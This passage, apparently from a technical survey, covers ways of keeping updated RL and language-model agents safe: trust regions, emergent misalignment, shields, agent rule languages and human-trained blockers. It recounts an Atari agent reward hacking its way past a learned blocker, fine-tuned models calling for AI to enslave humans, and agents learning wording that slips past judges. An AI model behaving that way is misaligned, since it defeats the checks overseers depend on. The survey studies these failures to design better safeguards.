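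Large problems are a further obstacle because they need a neural network or another approximation in place of a table of values. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still had no version that works with such approximations and keeps its guarantee at every step.

### The TRPO bound and its looser replacement

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any pair of policies. Their bound is:

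new return ≥ surrogate − (4εγ / (1 − γ)²) × D

In this bound, the surrogate is the old return plus the estimated gain, ε is the largest advantage of any action in any situation, and D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation. If an algorithm always maximises the right-hand side using exact advantages, the return never falls.

At γ = 0.99, the number in front of D is 39,600 times ε. To keep the penalty below a tenth of ε, the KL divergence would have to stay below 0.0000025. Schulman and colleagues found that steps this small were impractical, so their algorithm, TRPO, replaces the theoretical penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence across situations, instead of the largest. Their experiments used a limit of 0.01. Even if every situation stayed within that limit, the theoretical penalty could reach 396 times ε.

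In each round, TRPO runs the current policy to collect new records and estimates how well each action turned out. It then finds the direction of change that raises the surrogate fastest for a given KL divergence, and calculates the longest step in that direction that the limit allows. Finally, it shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the measured KL divergence is within the limit. Without this last check, the algorithm occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

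The main experiments used a simulated swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Their policies were small neural networks with 364 to 8,206 parameters. TRPO learned to control all three robots. The natural policy gradient, which used a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit, learned to control the swimmer and solve a simpler pole-balancing task, but its hopper and walker never moved forward. Only the pole-balancing task was small enough to test the stricter limit on the largest KL divergence. The version with that limit learned somewhat more slowly and gave a similar result.

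These experiments support the average limit as a way to keep learning stable, but they provide much less evidence about harm. The learning curves average five runs, so they can hide a bad update in a single run. The hopper trained for 200 rounds of a million simulated steps, and the simulator restarted whenever it fell over.

### Clipping, cost limits and reference models

TRPO's calculations are hard to scale to large networks. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, or PPO, which Schulman and other colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the limit with a simpler rule. For each recorded action, it calculates the ratio r of the new probability to the old one, and it maximises the average of:

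min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A)

The function clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) keeps r within those two limits, and c is often 0.2. If a record shows that paying without a receipt turned out well, and the old probability of doing so was 10%, the rule rewards raising it only up to 12% for that record. Clipping is weaker than a true limit, because training on other records changes the same weights and can still push the probability higher.

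Neither method distinguishes a harmless change from a dangerous one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) therefore added a separate limit on cost. The shop could count each payment to a fraudster as a cost of 1 and set a maximum expected total, d. Each update must then stay within the KL limit and keep the new policy's estimated cost at or below d. Achiam and colleagues report that the method trained simulated robots to move while staying within such limits.

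They also proved how wrong the estimate can be. If δ is the limit on average KL divergence and ε_C is the largest expected change in cost from switching to the new policy's action in any one situation, the true cost is at most:

d + √(2δ) × γε_C / (1 − γ)²

With TRPO's settings, the second term is about 1,400 times ε_C. Replacing ε_C with ε gives a bound on how much return a TRPO update can lose. The theory therefore covers the average limit used in practice, but the bound is far too loose to reassure anyone who relies on the agent.

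Language-model training often adds a *KL penalty*, which ties the model to a fixed reference, usually the version before reinforcement learning began. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used one in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The model's reward for an answer becomes:

reward − β × ln(new probability / reference probability)

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the reference pays 10% of the time and the reward for paying is 0.2 higher than for anything else. The best policy then pays 45% of the time with β at 0.1, and 86% with β at 0.05. The penalty slows the agent's shift towards what a badly chosen reward favours, but a large enough reward can still overcome it.

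A trust region compares each updated policy with the one before it, while this penalty compares every updated policy with the same starting point. The difference matters when an agent keeps learning for months.

### Why the guarantee fails for long answers

When a language model writes, each token is a decision and the situation is all the text so far, so an early change in wording affects every later decision. The exact correction is the long product of ratios from importance weighting, which becomes unusable over hundreds of tokens. The surrogate avoids this product by treating each token separately, and a trust region is supposed to keep the resulting error small.

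Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large that error can be. If T is the number of tokens and δ is the largest KL divergence at any token, the classical bound is:

error ≤ T(T − 1) × δ

The possible error at each token grows with the number of tokens before it, so the total grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the bound is 1,677, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible reward is 1.

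Li and colleagues derived several tighter bounds. The best one that uses only KL divergence is:

error ≤ 2T × √(δ × K)

Here K is the KL divergence over the whole answer. When K is 0.01, this bound is 8.2. Another version uses total variation, measured separately, and gives 4.1. The paper calls its guarantees "non-vacuous", but at these settings both bounds still exceed the largest possible reward, so they guarantee nothing either.

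The bound falls below 1 if the update is much smaller. Reducing δ to 0.000001 and K to 0.0001 gives 0.082, so the surrogate could still be wrong by 8.2 percentage points. Even this bound is of limited use, because an update with K at 0.0001 can change the success rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. That limit follows from *Pinsker's inequality*, by which total variation (the most that the probability of any event can change) is at most √(KL/2).

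To make the possible error smaller than the possible gain, δ has to fall to about one billionth. Another of the paper's bounds, (4/3) × T^(3/2) × δ, then limits the error to 0.035 percentage points, while the success rate can change by up to 0.14 points. At that size, an improvement can be proven, but a noticeable gain might take hundreds of updates. The error is easier to bound for short answers. With 100 tokens and the original δ of 0.0001, the same formula gives 0.13, and even the classical bound is just below 1.

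### A small average can hide a large change

All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, while TRPO limits the average. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average can control the largest value. For example, suppose the policy changes by a KL divergence of 1 in one situation, which occurs with probability p, and stays the same everywhere else. The average divergence is then p, which can be arbitrarily small, but the largest is still 1.

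In the shop, that situation might be a customer mentioning a particular brand of kettle, which happens once in 10,000 conversations. Li and colleagues weight KL divergence by the old probabilities, and with this weighting a divergence of 1 can raise the chance of payment from 10% to about 76%. The average divergence across all conversations would be 0.0001, well within TRPO's limit of 0.01. Anyone who discovered which brand triggers the change could exploit it whenever they wanted.

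Trust Region Masking calculates the divergence at every token of each recorded answer and leaves the whole answer out of that training step if any token exceeds the limit. In an experiment on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, training with masking was stable and accuracy rose steadily, whereas training with PPO's clipping was less stable. The limit on the largest divergence was 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the worked example, so the formal guarantee does not explain the stable training.

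The guarantee also requires the limit to hold in every situation the model could reach, including those absent from the records. The bound therefore applies only when masking removes nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating a share of accepted answers below 70% as a warning sign. A high share suggests that the limit holds in common situations, but a sample of a few thousand conversations could easily include nothing about the kettle brand.

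### The proposals of 2026

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, identify a different weakness in PPO. The ratio it clips can be a poor measure of how much probability an update moves. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the change, although only about one percentage point of probability has moved. A fall from 99% to 80% moves 19 points, but PPO doesn't clip it because the ratio is 0.81. Their method, DPPO, limits an estimate of the total variation or KL divergence instead of the ratio.

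A stability test used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even with very small learning rates. Most of the damage came from at most 0.5% of updates, which followed a wrong answer and cut the probability of one of its tokens by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking only those updates stabilised training, but blocking only cuts of more than 80 points did not. This supports the concern about averages, because a few extreme changes did most of the harm.

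Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that depends only on the expected total variation, summed over all tokens, rather than on the largest value. This bound avoids the problem of unseen situations but is weak for long answers. In Li and colleagues' example of 4,096 tokens, it could be as high as 18.

A uniform limit also treats all tokens alike, although early tokens affect everything that follows. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPPO, a method that allows less change in early tokens and more in late ones. It also keeps a running budget, so that an answer that has already drifted far from the old policy gets less room for further change. On competition mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter model, CPPO scored 54.8%, compared with 49.2% for DPPO and 49.0% for a version of Trust Region Masking that limits the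 average divergence. The version that limits the largest divergence has the closest link to the theory, but it scored only 20.3% with the settings that Li and colleagues had recommended.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, treat each of these rules as a combination of a divergence measure and a method for estimating it from samples. They tested twelve combinations on an 8-billion-parameter model. The best one, which used KL divergence and weighted each action's contribution by its old probability, averaged 41.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.7% for GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO, and 39.0% for DPPO.

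All three papers measure success mainly by reward or accuracy. DPPO lets the probabilities of rare tokens change by much larger ratios than PPO does, and Qi and colleagues found that loosening PPO's limits on rare tokens in both directions made training more efficient. A rare token may begin a useful new line of reasoning in mathematics, but in the refund agent it may issue a payment. If that token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the change in total variation is small, but at 10,000 conversations a day the agent would issue about 100 payments instead of one. PPO's clipping would have slowed that change, so looser limits on rare tokens could be worse for the shop even if they are better for mathematics.

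### Does a small step mean small harm?

Even a limit on the whole answer allows more harm than one might expect from its size. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 can make an event at most √(0.01/2), or about 7 percentage points, more likely. Events that already happen nearly half the time can come close to this maximum, for example by rising from 46.5% to 53.5%.

The probability of a rare event cannot rise by as many percentage points, but it can multiply. In the earlier refund example, the baseline paid a fraudster in 2 of every 10,000 conversations. For two outcomes, fraud or no fraud, a KL divergence limit of 0.01 allows this to reach about 46 in 10,000 if the divergence is weighted by the new probabilities. TRPO weights it by the old probabilities, which allows about 109. Many shops would consider either increase a serious failure, even though the update would pass the limit.

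A limit on the divergence at each token can be even looser. A divergence of 0.0001 per token can add up to 0.41 over 4,096 tokens, which allows an event to become up to 45 percentage points more likely.

Repeated updates make the problem worse because each one starts from where the last one ended. The table shows the highest possible rate of fraud if each new policy has a KL divergence of 0.01 from the previous one, weighted by the new probabilities, and the entire change goes toward making fraud more likely.

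| Updates | Highest possible rate of fraudulent payments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.46% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 40% |

This is a worst case, because random changes would partly cancel out. But if customers have learned to exploit an agent, every round may push it in the same direction. A company that updates its agent weekly could reach the last row in ten weeks without any single update exceeding the limit. A KL penalty against a fixed reference model resists this kind of drift. Cai and colleagues, following common practice, removed that penalty from every method they compared. Removing it is reasonable in mathematics, where a checker can verify each answer, but riskier when the reward is customer satisfaction.

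### Less forgetting, but no protection against broad misbehaviour

There is good evidence that small updates preserve old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. At similar performance on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of its ability on unrelated benchmarks.

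The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the new and original models, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. For the language model it explained 71%. The reinforcement learning had no explicit KL penalty. The researchers attribute its smaller steps to on-policy data, which is data produced by the policy being trained. In their account, the model learns from answers it already tends to give, so it reaches a nearby solution. In a further test, supervised examples chosen to minimise KL divergence led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

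This is encouraging for the refund agent, since forgetting is one source of regressions. However, the benchmarks measured abilities such as general knowledge and programming, and a model can keep these abilities and still become more likely to do harm.

Research on *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task, shows how this can happen. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear,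 although the code was the same. A 2026 version in *Nature* reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

These experiments show that an update cannot be judged by its subject. The shop might train its agent only on refund conversations, including some in which staff misled customers, and find that it has become dishonest about deliveries too. The experiments do not prove that a small KL divergence can cause broad misbehaviour, because the researchers trained the models on a narrow subject without limiting the size of the update, so the trained models may have been very different from the originals.

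A KL penalty can help here if it covers the right prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad medical advice and confined the damage to medicine by adding a KL penalty on prompts from other subjects. This kept the models' other behaviour close to the original. Without the penalty, training tended to produce the broadly misaligned solution, which fitted the data better and was more stable. The penalty did not apply to medical prompts, so the models still gave bad medical advice. For the refund agent, a penalty on conversations about deliveries could stop dishonesty from spreading there, but the shop would still need another safeguard for refunds.

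## Blocking unsafe actions by rule: the 2018 shielding experiments

A shield controls which actions an updated agent takes by checking each one before it takes effect. Limiting the size of the update does not provide this control. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues worked out how to compute a shield from a written rule and a rough model of the environment. They presented the method at a conference in 2018.

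A check for immediate harm often comes too late. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, because once it is about to fall, no action can save it. A shield therefore has to block actions that are harmless now but would later leave the agent with no safe action.

### The water tank

The paper's main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, the tank gains 1 to 2 litres if the inlet valve is open and nothing if it is closed, and it loses 0 to 1 litre as people use water. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent learns to save energy within these rules, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

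The designer first writes the rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next step". Part of the valve rule is:

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it must stay open for the two steps after that. A matching rule applies when the valve closes.

The designer then builds a coarse model of the environment. Here, the model records the water level to the nearest litre and the possible inflow and outflow, but leaves out energy use because it does not affect safety. The model may include events that never happen, but it must include every event that can.

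Finally, an algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses the valve position and an opponent, trying to break a rule, chooses any inflow and outflow the model allows. The game has 602 states: 100 water levels for each of six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two or at least three seconds), plus two special states. The algorithm first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the agent into a marked one, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever the opponent does.

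Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at level 97. One second later the level is at most 99, so a check of the next step alone would allow it. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, by which time the level could reach 103, above the tank's capacity of 100 litres. The tank can gain at most 6 litres in three seconds, so the shield allows opening only at level 94 or below. It can lose at most 3 litres in that time with the valve closed, so the shield allows closing only at level 3 or above. These limits let the tank end up exactly full or empty. The paper's rule forbids both, so its limits are 93 and 4.

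Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

### A guarantee that survives updates

The calculation does not use the agent's policy, so the guarantee covers every policy, including one that an update has ruined. An agent that constantly tries to open the valve would waste energy, but the tank would not overflow. Unlike a test on old records or a trust region, a shield requires no new work for each update. If the shop's shield stops all automatic payments once they reach £30,000 in a day, that limit holds after any update, as long as the update cannot change the shield.

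The shield's guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres a second, a rate the model doesn't allow for, the guarantee no longer holds. This is a problem for an agent that learns after release, because the changes in the world that make learning useful can also make the model wrong.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Koenighofer et al. (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. Pre-shielding works only if the learning algorithm can handle a changing set of actions. Post-shielding works with any agent, even one that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

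With correction, the designer must decide what the agent learns from a blocked choice. The agent can receive either a penalty or the reward that the replacement action earned. Neither option guarantees that the agent stops choosing unsafe actions. With the second, the best policy can include unsafe choices, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. If the shop's shield passes every payment request above £100 to staff, for example, the agent might learn to request £10,000 to get help from staff. This does no harm until someone removes the shield or raises the limit, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

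### What the experiments found

The researchers tested shields in small simulations. On a nine-by-nine grid, a robot had to visit marked areas in order without hitting a wall. Only the agents without a shield ever had negative total rewards, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster. On a larger grid with a moving obstacle, only one agent found the best route. Its shield accepted a ranked list of three actions and executed the first safe one.

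A simulated car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training when it had no shield, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues adds a game like Pac-Man, in which the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode. Computing each shield took less than seven seconds.

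These results show that enforcing safety doesn't have to slow learning, and can speed it up by preventing failed attempts. But the researchers knew the rules of each simulation, so they could write an accurate model of it. In the Atari game Seaquest, which the longer 2017 version of the paper covers, the agent received only screen images, while the shield got the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. The shield prevented every violation of its two rules about when to surface, without changing the agent's score. A shield in the real world would have to rely on sensors, which can be wrong.

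Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that a model is necessary whenever the safety of an action depends on the situation.

### Allowing a set level of risk

The original shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. Under such a shield, the refund agent could never pay anyone, since any customer might be a fraudster. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore used probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a model is to reach a given state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as:

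risk(s, a) = Σ (probability that a leads from s to s′) × (lowest achievable risk from s′)

The risk of an action a is the chance of an eventual violation if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows only the actions with the lowest risk.

Pranger and Könighofer also provide software that adds such a shield to standard Python training code. The software writes the environment model automatically for grid worlds built with their tools. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. With a shield set to a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1%, it fell in only a few times and earned high rewards earlier. The method still works only for small numbers of states. Automatic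 modelling also depends on the designers having defined every rule of the grid, so it cannot be used to model the shop's customers.

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole episode. If the agent takes 20 actions, each with a 1% chance of immediate harm, the chance of at least one harmful event is 18%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual probabilistic shields can fail for this reason. In a simulated power-management task with a 1% limit, an agent with such a shield reached a forbidden state 48% of the time.

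They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability, and a reckless action on either side always ends in disaster. If the limit allows disaster in at most half of runs, an agent that is reckless only on the left or only on the right satisfies it. Each run goes to only one side, so a shield that leaves both of those agents alone would also have to allow an agent that is reckless on both sides, which always ends in disaster.

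The method starts with a strict shield and adds permissions one at a time from records of the agent's choices. It keeps a new permission only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. The table compares shields on a simulated delivery drone controlled by an agent that ignores safety, with a risk limit of 20%.

| Shield | Chance of reaching a forbidden state | Share of actions allowed |
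|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Original type, no risk allowed | 0% | 21% |
| Limit on the added risk of each action | 24% | 100% |
| Built from records | 20% | 66% |

A shield built from records is safe for any policy. But what it permits depends on the old policy's choices, so after an update it would probably block more of the agent's actions until it had new records.

Heck and colleagues prove that adding permissions during an episode can break the safety guarantee even if every version of the shield is safe. In the left-or-right example, a shield that adapted immediately would permit the reckless action on whichever side the agent reached. Each version would permit it on only one side, but every run would end in disaster. Their method therefore changes the shield only between episodes.

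### A backup policy that learns

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) reduce the need for a ready-made model. They train a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield estimates the chance of a violation if the agent takes that action and then hands control to the backup. If the estimate is within that step's risk budget, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup acts. The step budgets add up to no more than the total risk the designer accepts. For example, a total of 5% spread evenly over 20 steps gives each step 0.25%.

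The proof holds for any task policy, so it also survives updates to that policy. It requires a backup that is safe enough from every starting point and correct estimates of risk. If the designer knows how the environment behaves, the guarantee applies from the start of training. If the agent must learn this from experience, the shield can make mistakes until it has enough data. The theorem for that case asks for a number of visits to every pair of state and action that grows with:

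(H/ε)² × S

H is the number of steps within which danger must appear, ε is the margin of risk and S is the number of states. With ten steps, a margin of 1% and 100 states, this comes to 100 million visits per pair. A constant and a logarithm increase the number further.

The practical results are better than this number suggests. In small simulated environments, the learned versions almost always met the required safety level. When the researchers gave the method full knowledge of the environment, it exceeded the requirement in three tasks. In a fourth, it reached 95.1% safety against a required 96%, a shortfall within the margin of error. In Seaquest, a version with neural networks earned more reward than the alternatives and had a low but nonzero rate of violations.

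### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tools, such as a command that issues a refund, and a program can intercept each command before it runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In this format, the shop could write:

```
rule @large_refund
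trigger issue_refund
check amount_over_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The response here is to ask a person. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or have a language model reconsider the choice.

Wang and colleagues tested rules on agents that run code, simulated household robots and self-driving software. The rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions by the robots and all traffic violations in the tested scenarios, and added milliseconds of delay. These results depend on rules that fit the hazards in the benchmarks. For example, the code benchmark covers 25 known types of vulnerability, and a new type might match no rule.

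Shielding also requires someone to write the rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. The driving rules it wrote prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A company could use a model to draft rules, but these gaps are large enough that people should review and extend the drafts.

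### Exact checks and judgements

A program can compare a refund with a £100 limit, or a file path with a list of forbidden folders, and get the same answer every time, regardless of the agent's wording or latest update. But an exact check can still cover too little. If the shop forbids one command from opening the payroll folder, a blocked agent may find another command that can copy the folder somewhere else. The rule therefore has to cover every tool that can reach the folder.

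Other rules need judgement, because a simple comparison can't establish whether a photograph shows real damage or whether a reply misleads a customer about their rights. The shop can ask a second language model, or use a blocker trained on human decisions, like the one in a 2017 Atari experiment. If the judge is the agent's own model, a bad update can damage both the agent and its safeguard. A separate judge that stays fixed avoids this problem, but the agent may learn which wording gets past it.

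In *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a language model turns policy documents, such as a company handbook, into rules in temporal logic. When an agent proposes an action, the system retrieves the relevant rules, uses models and other tools to decide whether each condition is true, and runs code to check the logic. This check is exact, but it relies on facts that may be wrong. If a model mistakenly records that a photograph shows a broken kettle, the code will approve a refund that the shop does not owe.

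The system also gives each rule a weight, because some extracted rules are inaccurate and treating them all as absolute would block too many safe actions. An action can therefore go ahead even if it breaks a low-weight rule, which the original shields would never allow.

In tests on six web environments, this system detected 90.1% of rule violations and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases. Suppose the shop's agent makes one payment decision in each of 10,000 daily conversations, and ten of those decisions break the rules. A judge with the same error rates would catch about nine of them and wrongly block about 480 safe ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. A fraudster who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of getting past it at least once, if its errors were independent. The unsafe examples in the tests came from deliberate attacks, so the rates may differ for an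 agent that has learned a bad habit.

### What is lost without a model

AgentSpec checks an action against current conditions but does not calculate where the action could lead, because nobody has a reliable model of what customers, websites or other programs will do next. The guarantee therefore shrinks from "this harm will never happen" to "this command will not run under these conditions". In the water tank, a rule that blocked opening the valve at level 100 would work exactly as written and still allow an overflow from level 97.

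A list of rules can also leave the agent with no safe action. The 2018 method guarantees that at least one is always available, as long as its model of the environment is right. Suppose a customer gives a new address, and the shop's agent cancels the order to re-enter it. If a spending rule then blocks the new order, the customer has no order, even though each rule worked as written. A shield with a model of the ordering system would have blocked the cancellation. An agent can safely stop in the middle of a conversation about a refund, because staff can take over, but stopping halfway through a series of linked changes may be unsafe.

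Designers can recover some of this foresight by modelling only the parts of the environment they control. The shop cannot predict its customers, but it knows how its payment system works and which steps it can reverse. A small model of that system could support a real shield for payments, while a judge handled the wording of replies.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

If the limit is £100 per refund, an agent could pay £90 four times for the same order, and the shield would allow every payment. The shop can prevent this with a rule that limits the total refunded on each order. This rule is still exact, but the shield must track earlier payments, just as the tank's shield tracks when the valve last moved.

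Other combinations involve different kinds of action. An agent may read a customer's address to arrange a delivery, and it may send messages to people outside the company, but together these permissions let it reveal the address to a stranger. Temporal logic can forbid the combination:

G(read private data → G ¬send outside message)

A shield could enforce the rule that once the agent has read private data, it may never send a message outside the company. This rule is safe but too strict for a refund agent, which has to reply to customers. A usable rule would let the agent reply only to the person whose data it had read, so the shield would need to track whose data that was.

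Rules like these cover only the combinations someone has thought of. Chen and colleagues give their judge a history of actions so that it can detect harm that builds up over several steps, but this reintroduces errors of judgement. Some harmful series of actions also span several conversations. For example, a fraudster with ten accounts can collect ten £90 refunds without exceeding any limit per order or per customer.

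The shop can limit the overall total without foreseeing how money might be lost. With 10,000 conversations a day, a limit of £100 per conversation still allows daily losses of £1 million. The daily limit keeps losses to £30,000, however the payments are divided and whatever the last update changed. If fraudsters reached that limit, honest customers would have to wait for staff to approve their refunds.

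## Human approval of risky actions: the 2017 Atari experiment

To use a shield, someone has to write down in advance what the agent must not do. People can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to write a rule for it, so a company can instead have a person watch the agent and step in. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on agents learning to play Atari games and measured how much of a person's time it took.

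The goal of the 2017 Atari experiment was for an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A self-driving car can drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot meet this standard because it relies on trial and error.

### From a person to a learned blocker

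At each step, the agent proposes an action. If the overseer judges it catastrophic, they send a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the game's reward. The software records each situation, the proposed action and the overseer's decision. The researchers use these records to train a *blocker*, a neural network that imitates the overseer and then replaces them. They set the blocker to stop an action even when its estimated chance of being catastrophic is low, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed catastrophe.

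Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They watched every frame for the first four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so they had time to react. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Since nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, the researchers chose one forbidden outcome for each game.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Without oversight | With the overseer, then the blocker |
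|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Over 10,000 catastrophes, or 5 per 1,000 frames | 0.1 per 1,000 frames |

The agents still learned to play well in Pong and Space Invaders. But the researchers had picked outcomes that an overseer can prevent at the last moment, without any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, staff overseeing the refund agent can stop a payment to a fraudster, but it is harder for them to prevent the loss of a customer after a series of unhelpful replies.

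### Why the blocker has to stay

The researchers also trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. Even so, these agents never stopped causing catastrophes.

In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions because of catastrophic forgetting. Once it had mastered the game, it seldom went near the forbidden zone, so it forgot to avoid it. The probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. While the agent continued to learn, it attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. That figure fell to three with learning switched off, and to zero when the agent was also made to choose its most probable action every time.

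A refund agent that has avoided a costly mistake for months may likewise start making it again after an unrelated update, so a blocker has to stay in place after training, just as a shield does.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, a cartoon bird collects points while a coyote chases it. Agents often learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the harder second level. This is reward hacking, and the first version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing it. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker presumably let this through because that position looked unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

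The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell from 2 per 1,000 frames to 0.1 per 1,000, but never reached zero.

A blocker learns from the behaviour of an early policy, but later policies reach situations that the early one never did. Each update also makes the attempts that the blocker misses more common, because they bring a reward while blocked attempts bring a penalty. A learned blocker is reliable only in situations that resemble its examples. The computed shields of 2018 don't have this weakness as long as their model is right.

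Suppose the shop trains a blocker on staff decisions about cash refunds. A later update teaches the agent to settle complaints with store credit instead. The blocker has no examples of fraudulent claims for credit, so it may allow all of these claims. If credit earns good ratings, the agent will offer it more often.

A blocker sometimes still works after the agent's policy changes. In Pong, where the danger looks much the same whichever agent is playing, the blocker stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

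Saunders and colleagues suggest repeating the human phase as the agent's behaviour shifts. Robotics researchers have since tried a blocker that keeps learning. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent learns alongside the robot's policy and decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person can still take over. This helps the blocker keep up with the policy, but the safeguard then changes after people have tested it.

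### The price of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The 166 was small because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. It rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone. If the researchers had started with such an agent, teaching the blocker the same rule would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms in which falling off a ledge could count as a catastrophe. An agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many. The researchers concluded that their method, as it stood, would not scale to harder settings.

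The formula implies a lot of reviewing for a company whose agent is already fairly good, because examples of harm are rare. The shop's baseline pays a fraudster in 2 of every 10,000 conversations, so collecting 120 such cases would mean reviewing 600,000 conversations. At 30 seconds each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, even if staff recognised every fraud. Saunders and colleagues propose looking for catastrophes deliberately, which the shop could do by staging fraudulent claims. They also propose calling the person only when the agent is close to an unfamiliar situation.

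### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, brought human approval into everyday use. An *approval prompt* pauses the agent until the user allows or rejects its next action. The user is usually busy with something else and may see only a line of code.

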